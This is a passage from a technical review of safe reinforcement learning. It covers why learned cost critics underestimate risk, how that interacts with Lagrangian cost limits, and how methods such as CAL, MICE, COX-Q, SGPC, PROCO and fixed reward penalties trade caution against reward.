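These figures overstate the risk in one respect. A neural network usually gives similar estimates to similar actions, so its errors tend to be correlated. If all ten actions shared the same error, the chance would be 16%, as for a single action. But a robot with continuous controls has far more than ten actions available, and gradient ascent on the critics moves its policy towards those with favourable estimates.

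An unsafe action whose cost is underestimated does harm only if the agent chooses it, which depends on its reward. Suppose the agent also has a safe action that earns a reward of 7 and that the critic correctly rates as safe. If the ten unsafe actions earn 5 each, an agent that discards actions with estimated costs above the limit and then maximises reward will always take the safe one. If they earn 10 each, it will take an unsafe one 82% of the time.

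Suppose the critic estimates the cost of the shortcut at the junction as 1.8 when the true value is 4. This is below the limit of 2, so an agent that filters by cost keeps all three options and takes the shortcut for its reward of 10. An agent with a Lagrange multiplier compares 10 − 1.8λ for the shortcut with 7 − λ for the detour, leaving out the term with d. It switches to the detour only when λ exceeds 3.75, whereas with the correct estimate it would switch at 1.

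### When the wrong estimate also sets the price

Whether λ reaches 3.75 depends on how the agent measures the cost it compares with the limit. Some agents use the cost critic's estimates, while others add up the costs of recent episodes.

In the first case, the critic underestimates the cost of the shortcut. The robot starts with λ = 0 and takes the shortcut. The critic's estimate of 1.8 is below the limit, so λ stays at 0, and the robot takes the shortcut on every run at a true cost of twice the limit. Starting with a high λ only delays this. The robot takes the detour for a while, but the detour's estimated cost is also below the limit, so λ falls until the robot switches to the shortcut.

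If the agent uses measured costs instead, each run through the yard costs 2 more than the limit. With a step size of 0.3, λ rises by 0.6 each time and reaches 4.2 after seven runs, when the robot switches to the detour. With accurate estimates, it would have switched after two. From then on, λ cycles through 4.2, 3.9 and 3.6. The robot takes the shortcut on one run in three, as it did with accurate estimates, and the average cost is again 2.

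The same wrong estimate therefore causes a permanent violation in one design and five extra dangerous runs in the other. The second result depends on the error staying fixed and on λ being free to rise. If the critic's cost estimate for the shortcut were no higher than its estimate for the detour, no value of λ would make the robot choose the detour.

### Why cost errors do more harm than reward errors

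Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between reward and cost errors to how the agent uses the estimates. Inaccurate reward estimates can still improve a policy if they rank the actions correctly. But the agent compares cost estimates with a fixed limit, so even a small error can put a policy on the wrong side of that limit and move λ in the wrong direction.

The difference between reward errors and cost errors is clearest when the error is the same for every action. If the reward critic overrates all three options at the junction by 5, the robot's choice doesn't change. If the cost critic underrates all three by 2.2, their ranking at any given λ doesn't change either, but the shortcut's estimated cost falls to 1.8. An agent that uses the cost critic's estimates to adjust λ will then lower it to zero.

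When an agent subtracts cost, weighted by λ, from reward, the size of the differences between rewards matters as well as their rank. If the reward critic estimates the shortcut's value at 13 when the true value is 10, the λ needed to reject it doubles from 1 to 2. As long as the cost estimates are right, the agent detects that it is over the cost limit and keeps raising λ until it is high enough, but an error in those estimates can prevent this correction.

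Cost estimates that are too high also mislead the agent, but the results are milder. If the critic estimates the detour's cost at 2.5 when the true cost is 1, and λ is updated from the critic's estimates, λ rises until the robot waits instead. λ then falls again, and the robot ends up waiting unnecessarily on about one run in five, which loses reward but does no harm.

The same underestimate matters more when the cost limit is low. An underestimate of 1 is 4% of a limit of 25 but half of a limit of 2. *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes the poor results of Lagrangian agents under low cost limits to inaccurate critics.

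### Where the data are thin

A critic is least reliable for actions and events that are rare in its training data. An agent that can try actions out can partly correct these errors. If it takes an action whose cost the critic has underestimated, it incurs the true cost, and the critic's next update raises the estimate, though only after a violation has occurred. Overestimates may last longer, because the agent avoids those actions and so never observes their true cost.

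In offline learning, the agent cannot correct its estimates by trying actions and observing the results. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) describes how a policy that maximises its critic's estimates drifts towards out-of-distribution actions that the critic has wrongly rated highly. A policy that favours low estimated costs is drawn in the same way to actions whose costs are underestimated. Several offline methods therefore treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous by default. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), for example, raises the cost estimates for these actions and lowers their reward estimates.

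Agents that learn online from stored experience face a weaker version of the problem. Much of their data comes from older versions of the policy, which visited different states and took different actions. Wu and colleagues expect these off-policy methods to make larger errors than on-policy methods, which learn only from runs of the current policy.

Rare accidents also cause underestimation. Suppose one crossing of the yard in a hundred ends in a crash with a cost of 100, so the expected cost per crossing is 1. A set of 50 recorded crossings has a 60% chance of containing no crash, and nothing in such a set would train a critic to predict a cost. Sets that do contain a crash give estimates of 2 or more, so the estimates would be right when averaged over many sets, but most agents would underestimate the danger.

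Gao and colleagues add two problems that arise during training. First, a critic's initial estimates tend to be too low where the true cost is high. If the estimate for the shortcut starts at 0 and each update closes a tenth of the gap to the true value of 4, the shortcut looks permitted until the seventh update, when the estimate passes the limit of 2. Second, the network can forget hazards. Once an agent has learned to avoid a hazard, it collects few new examples of it. As the network trains on other data, its estimates for the hazard can drift, and the policy may return to it.

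### A cure for reward errors that makes cost errors worse

Designers have long known that reward critics overestimate. In *Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt introduced a method that uses two separate estimates of each value and found that the result can be too low. TD3, a popular later method, trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate. If both critics are right on average and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate averages 0.56 below the true value, which offsets some of the overestimation from choosing the highest-rated action.

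Selection bias already makes cost estimates too low, so taking the lower of two estimates adds another 0.56 to the underestimate. For this reason, Xu and colleagues use the lower estimate for reward but not for cost. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar change to a different correction, taking a term from an existing reward critic and reversing its sign for the cost critic.

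An agent can take the higher of two cost estimates, just as it can take the lower of two reward estimates, but Gao and colleagues found that this left some underestimation in place. Many agents don't correct for the underestimation at all. SAC-Lagrangian, for example, adds a Lagrange multiplier to Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used off-policy method. The version used as a baseline in *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) takes the lower of two reward critics' estimates, which gives some protection against selection bias, but it has only one cost critic, so its cost estimates have no such protection.

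### Three measurements of cost critics

Researchers can check a cost critic by running the current policy many times, averaging the discounted cost, and comparing the result with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lagrangian on two tasks, with 100 episodes for each comparison. The critic severely underestimated the cost during training, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

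Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy methods, using 1,000 episodes per comparison. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits how far each update can change the policy and uses predicted cost to keep the new policy within the cost limit. PID-Lagrangian sets λ with a controller that also responds to how quickly the cost is changing. The critics of both methods consistently underestimated the cost across several environments. This extends the finding of Wu and colleagues to methods that use only fresh data, where old data can't be the main cause of underestimation.

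Using more episodes makes the reference value more precise. If the discounted cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 5, the average has a standard error of 0.5 over 100 episodes and about 0.16 over 1,000. But more episodes don't guarantee a fair comparison. In the SGPC paper, Liu and colleagues correct their critic by comparing its average estimate over stored states with the average cost of whole episodes. They caution that the two averages cover different states and different lengths of remaining time, so the gap is only a rough guide to the critic's error.

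For the third measurement, Chen and colleagues examined planners that draft whole trajectories, using predictors that estimate a draft's total cost while the planner is still removing noise from it. On several offline DSRL tasks, the correlation between predicted and true cost was low and unstable. A planner that relies on such a predictor may steer away from danger at the wrong moment or fail to steer away when it should.

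Low correlation and underestimation are different faults. A predictor that always gives half the true cost is always too low, yet its correlation with the true cost is 1. If it instead gives random numbers around the right average, the correlation is 0 but there is no overall bias. The result from Chen and colleagues shows that these predictors can't reliably distinguish high-cost drafts from low-cost ones, but it doesn't show whether they underestimate cost.

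### Does underestimation cause the violations?

Gao and colleagues state that underestimation leads directly to unsafe actions. Their measurements and those of Wu and colleagues show that the two occur together, but this would also happen if unsafe actions caused the underestimation. A critic's estimates lag behind changes in the policy. If something other than underestimation pushes a policy into a costly region, so that its true cost jumps from 1 to 4, the critic's estimate will still be near 1 for a while.

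Policies can also break the limit when the estimates are correct. At the junction, a robot with perfect cost values still takes the shortcut on every third run, because λ falls whenever the robot is under the limit. In the SGPC paper, Liu and colleagues give this as one reason for the Lagrangian agents' violations. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also found that updating λ very often, with many samples from earlier policies, made it overshoot and kept it from settling.

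In the SGPC experiments, the size of the violations varied widely. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the cost limit of 25 in four of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but in three of those it was no higher than 27.1. In the fourth, a running task called HalfCheetah, the average was 195 with a standard deviation of 389. The figures would be roughly the same if one of the five trained agents broke the speed limit at almost every step and the other four hardly ever did. A bias of similar size in every run would not by itself explain this pattern, though it could make an occasional run with very high cost more likely.

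Experiments that change the estimates are better evidence of causation. When Wu and colleagues deliberately raised SAC-Lagrangian's cost estimates, the policy stayed within the cost limit more reliably. We would expect this if low estimates had caused the violations, but it isn't conclusive, because adding 1 to every cost estimate has the same effect as lowering the limit by 1, and a lower limit should reduce the cost of even an agent with a perfect critic.

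Gao and colleagues ran a comparison that partly addresses this problem. Their method adds a learned extra cost in states that resemble past dangers, and they tested replacing it with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15. Violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so raising the estimates further did not reliably make the agent safer. The fixed costs also reduced reward, and the learned cost gave the best results. It therefore seems to matter where the critic is wrong, as well as how low its estimates are on average.

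*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of the link through λ. The researchers trained simulated robots that see through a camera, and at first set λ from the cost critic's estimates. The critic's bias kept the agents from learning safe policies, even with the techniques from TD3. The researchers then set λ from the actual cost of each training episode, while the policy still used the critic to choose actions. With that change, the agents learned safe policies in five of six tasks. In the sixth, the average cost stayed slightly above the limit until the researchers tripled the speed at which λ adjusts.

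This agrees with the calculation at the junction, where the same wrong estimate did lasting harm only when it was also used to set λ. Hogewind and colleagues don't report whether their critic's estimates were too low or too high, so their result supports only the wider claim that critic errors can cause violations through their effect on λ.

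## Do cautious cost estimates prevent this, and what do they give up?

If an agent tends to pick actions whose cost its critic underestimates, its designers can use a cautious cost estimate, which adds a margin to the critic's prediction. The margin can be based on disagreement among several critics, resemblance to past accidents, measured costs, or a written description of danger. Violations continue if the margin is too small, but the agent avoids safe actions if it is too large.

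### A margin for disagreement

CAL, which Wu and colleagues built by modifying Soft Actor-Critic, trains four or six cost critics and replaces the single cost estimate with

mean of the critics' estimates + k × standard deviation of their estimates

The reasoning is that the critics' estimates are similar where data is plentiful and differ where data is scarce. The researchers set k to 0.5 in all but one of their benchmark tasks.

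Suppose five critics estimate the cost of the shortcut at 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4. The mean is 1.8, which is within the limit of 2. The standard deviation is 0.42, so with k = 0.5 the cautious estimate is 2.01. An agent that discards every action with an estimated cost above the limit now narrowly rejects the shortcut.

CAL uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, instead of discarding actions, and it updates λ from the cautious estimate. λ settles where the average estimate equals the limit of 2, so an estimate for the shortcut that is just over the limit hardly helps. If the critics agree that the detour costs 1, the average estimate reaches 2 when the robot takes the shortcut on about 99% of its runs, and the true average cost is then almost 4. With k = 2, the cautious estimate for the shortcut is 2.65, the robot takes the shortcut on 61% of its runs, and the true average cost is 2.8. The estimate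 reaches the shortcut's true cost of 4 only when k is about 5.2.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler rule, taking the highest of the critics' estimates, which here would be 2.4. The paper describes this as a heuristic for making underestimation less likely. The method's prediction errors were largest on HalfCheetah, a running task, where the agent also behaved more conservatively.

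### Critics that share an error

In the example, all five critics underestimate the cost of the shortcut by at least 1.6. The standard deviation of their estimates reflects little of this error because it measures how far the estimates are from each other, which can be much less than how far they are from the true cost.

Suppose each critic's error has standard deviation σ, and any two critics' errors have correlation ρ. With many critics, the spread of their estimates is about σ√(1 − ρ), while the error of their mean has a standard deviation of about σ√ρ. If the errors are independent, the mean is accurate and the margin is hardly needed. If ρ = 0.9, the spread is 0.32σ but the error of the mean is typically 0.95σ, so k has to be 3 just to cover a typical error.

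CAL's critics are likely to share errors because they have the same architecture and learn from the same data, with only their initial weights differing. If the data contain 50 crossings of the yard and no crash, all the critics can learn to predict a cost near zero. They then barely disagree, so adding k times their disagreement hardly raises the cost estimate. Wu and colleagues saw a milder form of this on PointButton2, a navigation task with rare costs, where even the cautious estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training. Gao and colleagues likewise blame correlation between networks for the underestimation that remains when an agent takes the higher of two cost estimates.

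The margin still helps in practice. When Wu and colleagues set k to zero, violations rose markedly, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned a policy within the limit. Adding critics generally lowered cost, but the effect was small except on a harder task.

They also tested CAL on a live advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy bid for advertising slots and had to give each advertiser a minimum return. The platform could update the policy only once a week. In the fourth week CAL had the lowest violation rate of the five methods, but it was still 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for the next best.

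### How caution shrinks the choice of policies

If the cautious estimate is never below the true cost, it rules out every policy that exceeds the allowance, but it also rules out some that don't. Suppose the cautious estimates at the junction are 5 for the shortcut and 1.5 for the detour, when the true costs are 4 and 1. The robot can then take the shortcut on only one run in seven, compared with one in three if it knew the true costs. Its average reward falls from 8 to 7.4, and its true average cost is 1.4, which is 0.6 below its allowance.

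CAL tries to recover this reward with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the usual score:

Q_r − λ(Q̂_c − d) − (m/2)(Q̂_c − d)²

Here Q̂_c is the cautious estimate averaged over states, and m is a constant, set to 10 in most tasks. When the estimate is so far below the limit that these terms would reward the policy for incurring more cost, CAL drops both of them. The result is the same as replacing λ with

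max(0, λ + m(Q̂_c − d))

Suppose λ = 3 and d = 2. A cautious estimate of 2.2 immediately raises the effective weight on cost to 5, while an estimate of 1.8 lowers it to 1, although λ itself hardly changes. This corrects the policy more strongly when it exceeds the limit and reduces unnecessary pressure when it is below.

This keeps the policy close to the limit, where it collects more data. As the critics train on these data, their estimates differ less, the margin shrinks, and the policy can move closer to the true limit. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues found that the differences between the critics' estimates fell towards zero during training and that the cautious estimate approached the measured cost. Without the squared term, reward and cost oscillated severely. When m was too large, reward improved slowly.

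### A memory of dangerous states

MICE, the method from Gao and colleagues, gets its margin from experience of harm. It stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost, after compressing each one into a shorter list of numbers. It then compares every new state with the ten most similar states in this memory and computes an extra cost:

c_I = √(sum of ξ / (l² + ξ) over the ten nearest memories)

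where l is the distance to a memory and ξ is 0.001. If all ten memories match the present state exactly, the extra cost is √10, or about 3.2. If they are all at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE rescales these numbers before using them, but the extra cost remains concentrated around known dangers.

The cost critic learns from the target c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′), where β controls the size of the extra cost. MICE compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost measured on recent runs. It raises β if the estimate is too low and lowers it if the estimate is too high, which prevents the margin from growing without limit.

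The formula for β also contains a factor γⁿ, where n is the number of updates. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so the extra cost shrinks even if the danger remains. If the critic forgets a hazard late in training, the memory may offer little protection.

The main tests covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, six training runs per method and 10 million steps per run. Gao and colleagues report that MICE had fewer violations than the competing methods and earned similar or better reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were much closer to the measured costs than those of ordinary critics.

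In the earlier comparison, fixed extra costs did worse than the learned one. A fixed cost raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states equally, so it doesn't help the policy tell which states to avoid. That can explain the lower reward, but not why a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than one of 3, since the larger one should still have lowered the average cost. Unstable training might be the reason.

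Building a memory of accidents also requires examples of accidents. Gao and colleagues suggest taking them from recorded data in fields such as driving, where collecting new examples of danger is too expensive.

### Limiting how the agent explores

An agent that learns by trial and error can do harm while exploring, even if its final policy is safe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, which combines cautious critics with a limit on exploration.

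COX-Q has five cost critics, each of which predicts a range of possible total costs instead of a single average. It pools these predictions and can discard the lowest. Suppose ten pooled predictions for the shortcut are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 1.8, or 2.25 without the two lowest. If all ten were 0, discarding some would not change the mean, so this method also fails when all the critics miss the same risk.

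In the experiments, COX-Q discarded low predictions of cost only on the running tasks. Li and colleagues found that discarding too many predictions hindered learning on the navigation tasks, where costs and large rewards are rare. On those tasks, the agent instead used a high cost estimate based on the costlier half of the predicted outcomes.

To explore, COX-Q shifts each action towards a higher estimated reward. If the current action already exceeds the cost limit, it removes any part of the shift that would raise cost or lower reward. It also restricts the size of the shift to

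(d − Q_c) / (rate at which cost rises along the shift)

If the remaining allowance is 1 and cost rises by 4 per unit, the largest allowed shift is 0.25. If the critic underestimates the current cost by 0.5, the limit becomes 0.375. Because such errors can allow too large a shift, COX-Q also reduces its exploration in the running and navigation tasks when recently measured costs are too high.

On the running tasks, its policies had almost no cost in testing and stayed near or below the limit during most of training. On the navigation tasks, the agent broke the limit early on, while the critics were underestimating cost. The exploration rule made little difference there, because the reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of early exploration steps. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than exploration.

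The last test was simulated driving among other vehicles. Each collision, departure from the road or serious traffic violation added a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01 per episode. The table gives the number of collisions and timeouts (failures to reach the goal within 60 seconds) in 2,000 test episodes. ORAC is another exploring agent, tested here with the same type of critic as COX-Q.

| Scenario | Collisions: CAL | Collisions: ORAC | Collisions: COX-Q | Timeouts: CAL | Timeouts: ORAC | Timeouts: COX-Q |
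|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | 23 | 18 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | 36 | 28 | 21 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q had the best results overall, but it still far exceeded the cost limit. Its 103 unsafe events in the overtaking scenario amount to an average cost of at least 0.5 per episode, about 50 times the limit. In the other two scenarios, its average cost was at least 7 times the limit. CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios, for example 739 compared with 1,123 at the intersection. The researchers trained each agent only once, so small differences between the columns may be due to chance.

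### Correcting the critic's average error

SGPC, from Liu and colleagues, shifts all of the cost critic's estimates by the same amount, the gap between the average estimate and the average measured cost. If the average estimate is 1.5 and the average measured cost is 2.3, SGPC adds 0.8 to every estimate.

This correction can lower estimates as well as raise them, so it is cautious only when the critic has underestimated costs. It also assumes the error is about the same everywhere. At the junction, adding 0.8 to both estimates would raise the shortcut's from 1.8 to 2.6, still far below its true cost of 4, and the detour's from 1 to 1.8, well above its true cost of 1.

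SGPC uses the corrected estimates to look for safer actions. For each state in a training batch, it generates 15 or 63 small random changes to the policy's action and compares them with no change. It selects for small changes and low predicted violations of the limit. The chosen action becomes a reference, and training pulls the policy towards it. The weight on this pull grows whenever SGPC finds a safer reference and never falls, unlike λ, which drops once the agent is within the limit. When the agent acts in the environment, it uses the policy's actions without correction.

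Liu and colleagues tested two versions on eight tasks, with five training runs per task. With a cost limit of 25, both versions kept their average cost at or below 15.6 on every task, whereas SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four. They also tried a limit of 5 on four tasks, and the highest average cost was 3.0.

These results don't show how much the corrected estimates contributed, because the researchers did not run a version without the correction. They did remove other parts of the training objective, including the pull towards the reference. SGPC also updates λ from the uncorrected critic, evaluated at the safer reference action. The constant pull towards safer actions may account for most of the improvement.

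### When the data contain no harm

All of these methods need some experience of danger. Offline data may contain none, because people stopped the robot before anything went wrong. The data may then include a car 40 metres from a wall, travelling at 30 metres per second, that is labelled safe because it had not yet crashed.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PROCO. A language model is given a written description of the task and the safety rule, and is instructed to be stricter than the rule. It writes a program that labels states safe or unsafe. PROCO checks that the program catches all of 100 unsafe examples, and also checks what share of the recorded safe states it labels unsafe. If the program fails either check, the language model gets feedback and tries again.

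PROCO then trains a model of how the environment responds to actions. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates a few steps ahead and keeps the runs that reach an unsafe state. It uses these runs to learn V_h, the value that marks which states still offer a safe way out. The model consists of several networks, and PROCO uses the most dangerous of their predictions.

Even with full braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car in the example hits the wall after 1.7 seconds. If the stricter rule labels everything within 10 metres of the wall as unsafe, the car reaches an unsafe state after 1.2 seconds. The simulation then needs fewer steps to detect the danger, so its errors have less time to build up.

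Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline methods and tested them on 17 tasks, after removing all violations from the training data. In the table, a normalised cost of 1 means a cost of 10 per episode, the most that counts as safe. A normalised reward of 0 is the lowest reward in the original data, and 1 is the highest.

| Method | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
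|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |

Safety was poor when either the strict rule or the checks were missing. Among three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 gave less safe ones.

### The price in reward

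PROCO reduced average reward by between half and nearly three quarters, but this overstates how much reward caution gives up, because the original methods earned much of theirs by breaking the limit, which no safe agent could do. Still, on five of the 17 tasks, FISOR with PROCO had a normalised reward of 0.02 or less, close to that of the robot that waits at the junction. When Xue and colleagues put all the violations back into the data, FISOR with PROCO was safer than FISOR alone but earned less.

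It is fairer to compare only agents that stay within the cost limit. The table does this for the SGPC tests with a limit of 25. For each task, it shows which of the five competing off-policy methods got the highest reward while keeping its average cost within the limit.

| Task | Best competitor: reward | Best competitor: cost | SAC-SGPC: reward | SAC-SGPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,540 | 20.0 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
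| HalfCheetah | 2,521 | 3.0 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | 1,244 | 10.8 | 1,121 | 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 2,680 | 14.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 | 0.5 | 6,006 | 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 | 23.1 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 35.2 | 20.5 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

SAC-SGPC earned more reward than the best of five competitors on four of the five running tasks, so caution need not reduce reward when the alternative is unstable training. On the three navigation tasks, it incurred little more than half of the permitted cost and earned 4% to 16% less than the best competitor. Choosing the best competitor separately for each task favours the competitors, but the navigation results are what one would expect if the best permitted policy reaches the cost limit.

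For CAL, a larger k generally lowered cost but could also limit reward. The number of training updates also matters. Wu and colleagues usually made 20 updates per environment step. Li and colleagues made only one when they tested CAL, because more updates quickly made it too cautious on tasks where each step's cost is either 0 or 1. In the original running tests, the cost was the robot's speed, which gives the critic much more information than a 0-or-1 cost.

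In the driving test, ORAC's caution led to timeouts without a clear gain in safety. When overtaking, ORAC had about as many collisions as COX-Q, but it timed out in 44% of the episodes, while COX-Q never did.

### What the theorems cover

Each of these methods has some mathematical support, but none of it guarantees that an agent with a learned critic will stay within the true cost limit.

CAL's theorem applies to the learned estimate. It shows that changes in the policy and in λ die down near a local optimum if m is large enough, training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and the optimum meets certain regularity conditions. This stability doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate, so a policy can settle where the estimated cost is 2 and the true cost is almost 4.

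Gao and colleagues prove that after each update of MICE, the true cost is at most the limit d, minus the total extra cost, plus an allowance for the change in policy. With their settings, the allowance is about 1,400 times ε, where ε measures how much the new policy's next action can change expected cost in the worst state. Even an ε of 0.02 gives an allowance of 28, which is more than the limit of 25. The proof also uses true cost values. Lowering d by the total extra cost would give the same bound. A separate theorem shows that MICE's estimates converge to the correct values, but only if the values are stored in a finite table and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

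Li and colleagues state that the exploration rules of COX-Q are optimal assuming the cost estimates are accurate. They add that COX-Q does not effectively control exploration costs when the estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

The lemmas for SGPC also assume the true cost critic. They show that any policy that satisfies the constraints of SGPC's stricter problem also satisfies those of the original, and that the two problems have the same solution if the original solution passes SGPC's test. The original solution may fail that test. At the junction, the best policy takes the shortcut one time in three. If the detour counts as a nearby safer action, SGPC's test rules out the shortcut entirely, and the best achievable reward falls from 8 to 7.

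PROCO's main theorems assume that its model of the environment is accurate or has a bounded error, and that V_h has been learned perfectly. A further theorem drops the assumption about the model and shows that, for any recorded state, adding PROCO either doesn't lower the estimated danger or leaves the state marked as unsafe. Xue and colleagues conclude that PROCO won't make a policy less safe through underestimation, but a policy can still become less safe when PROCO is added. On the Walker2d task, LSPC alone had a normalised cost of 0 and a reward of 0.80. With PROCO, its cost rose to 2.08, twice the limit, and its reward fell to 0.50.

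## Can a penalty inside the reward replace a separate cost limit?

The simplest way to make an agent account for cost is to subtract it from the reward at a fixed rate λ, set in advance. The agent then learns from the single signal r − λc and needs neither a cost limit nor a second critic. This can work very well if the agent must never do harm and can avoid it, but it usually fails if the agent is allowed a certain amount of cost and should use it well.

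### What a fixed penalty selects

At the junction, as before, the robot takes the shortcut if λ is below 1, takes the detour if λ is between 1 and 7, and waits if λ is above 7. With a cost limit of 2, the best permitted policy is a mixture of the shortcut and the detour, which none of these ranges produces. At λ = 1, the shortcut, the detour and every mixture of the two have the same penalized reward, so the penalty doesn't favor the best permitted policy over always taking the shortcut, which has twice the permitted cost.

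Some other limits are easier:

| Cost limit | Best permitted policy | Reward | Penalties that single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waiting | 0 | Above 7 |
| 0.5 | Detour half the time, otherwise waiting | 3.5 | None |
| 1 | Detour | 7 | Between 1 and 7 |
| 2 | Shortcut a third of the time, otherwise detour | 8 | None |
| 4 or more | Shortcut | 10 | Below 1 |

A fixed penalty can replace a separate cost limit when the best policy is a single route, but if the best policy is a mixture of routes, a penalty can at best make it tie with worse policies.

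Another advantage of a limit of zero is that any penalty above 7 gives the right policy, so a designer who doesn't know the threshold can guess high. With a limit of 1, a penalty that is too high leaves the robot waiting at the junction.

### When a large enough penalty is both safe and optimal

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a penalty inside the reward can replace a separate cost limit in a large class of problems. The paper considers failures that end the run, such as a crash, and subtracts a one-off penalty p from the reward when the agent fails. There is a finite threshold p\* above which every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe when started from any state in the feasible region, and earns as much of the original reward as any policy that never fails.

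The proof compares states inside and outside the feasible region. Inside it, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its value doesn't depend on p. Outside it, every policy fails within some number of steps T, so raising p by 1 lowers the best attainable value by at least γ^T. If p is large enough, leaving the feasible region is therefore worse than any outcome of staying in it. Raising p further changes only the values of states that an optimal agent never enters.

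The theorem requires that rewards are bounded, that the agent starts inside the feasible region, and that an action in a given state always has the same result. A single number T must bound the time to failure from every state outside the region, and the policy must be optimal for the exact values. The theorem also holds if the agent can continue after failure, but the penalty must then be larger.

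The required penalty grows quickly with T. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but if it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls. With the paper's default settings, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time. By the same formula, it must exceed 39 if the fall takes 3 units and 295 if it takes 5. The robot starts earning reward as soon as it falls, but the penalty comes only when it lands, so discounting shrinks it.

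The penalty has to be larger when more reward is available in states from which failure is certain. In another example, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns reward only for holding a stable position at the right distance, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the required penalty is 111, because it collects reward even while passing through the target zone too fast to avoid failure.

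Penalties for ordinary behaviour can have a similar effect. When Massiani and colleagues instead penalised high speed and thruster use, the failure penalty had to be at least 136, because these penalties made some safe states less attractive than unsafe ones.

### Calculating a sufficient penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula that a designer can calculate from four numbers. In their version, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent that leaves the feasible region reaches an unsafe state within H steps. An optimal policy then always takes safe actions if

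C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then −C forever, a total of

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe and collect at least r_min at every step, for a discounted total of at least r_min / (1 − γ). The formula gives the values of C for which this total is larger than the total after an unsafe action.

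The table applies this to rewards between 0 and 1. The agent receives the penalty C at every step after failure, so the third column gives the equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure, C / (1 − γ). The last two rows use the earlier example of a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 3.75 seconds to stop from its top speed of 30 metres per second, or 38 steps if it makes ten decisions a second.

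| Discount and time to failure | Smallest C | Equivalent single payment | Most the agent could ever earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, H = 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 100 |
| γ = 0.9, H = 20 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| γ = 0.99, H = 38 (car) | 0.47 | 47 | 100 |
| γ = 0.9, H = 38 (car) | 54 | 538 | 10 |

An agent that discounts the future steeply needs a penalty far larger than any reward it could earn to deter it from unsafe actions. A penalty this large is sufficient but often larger than necessary, because it covers a worst case that rarely occurs, in which the unsafe action earns the maximum reward until the crash and the safe action earns the minimum forever.

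Thomas and colleagues built a method called SMBPO around the formula. It learns several models of how the environment responds to actions and simulates ten steps ahead, so the agent can meet many dangers in simulation first. It also recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robot tasks, it earned rewards comparable to those of several other safe methods, with far fewer violations. The safety theorem for learned models applies to an agent that uses the worst of its models' predictions. In the experiments, the agent used their average, which worked better, probably because assuming the worst made it too cautious to explore.

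SMBPO also trains two critics on the penalised reward and uses the lower estimate. One advantage of combining the signals is that the lower estimate helps avoid both overestimating reward and underestimating cost. A separate cost critic would need the higher estimate to avoid underestimating cost.

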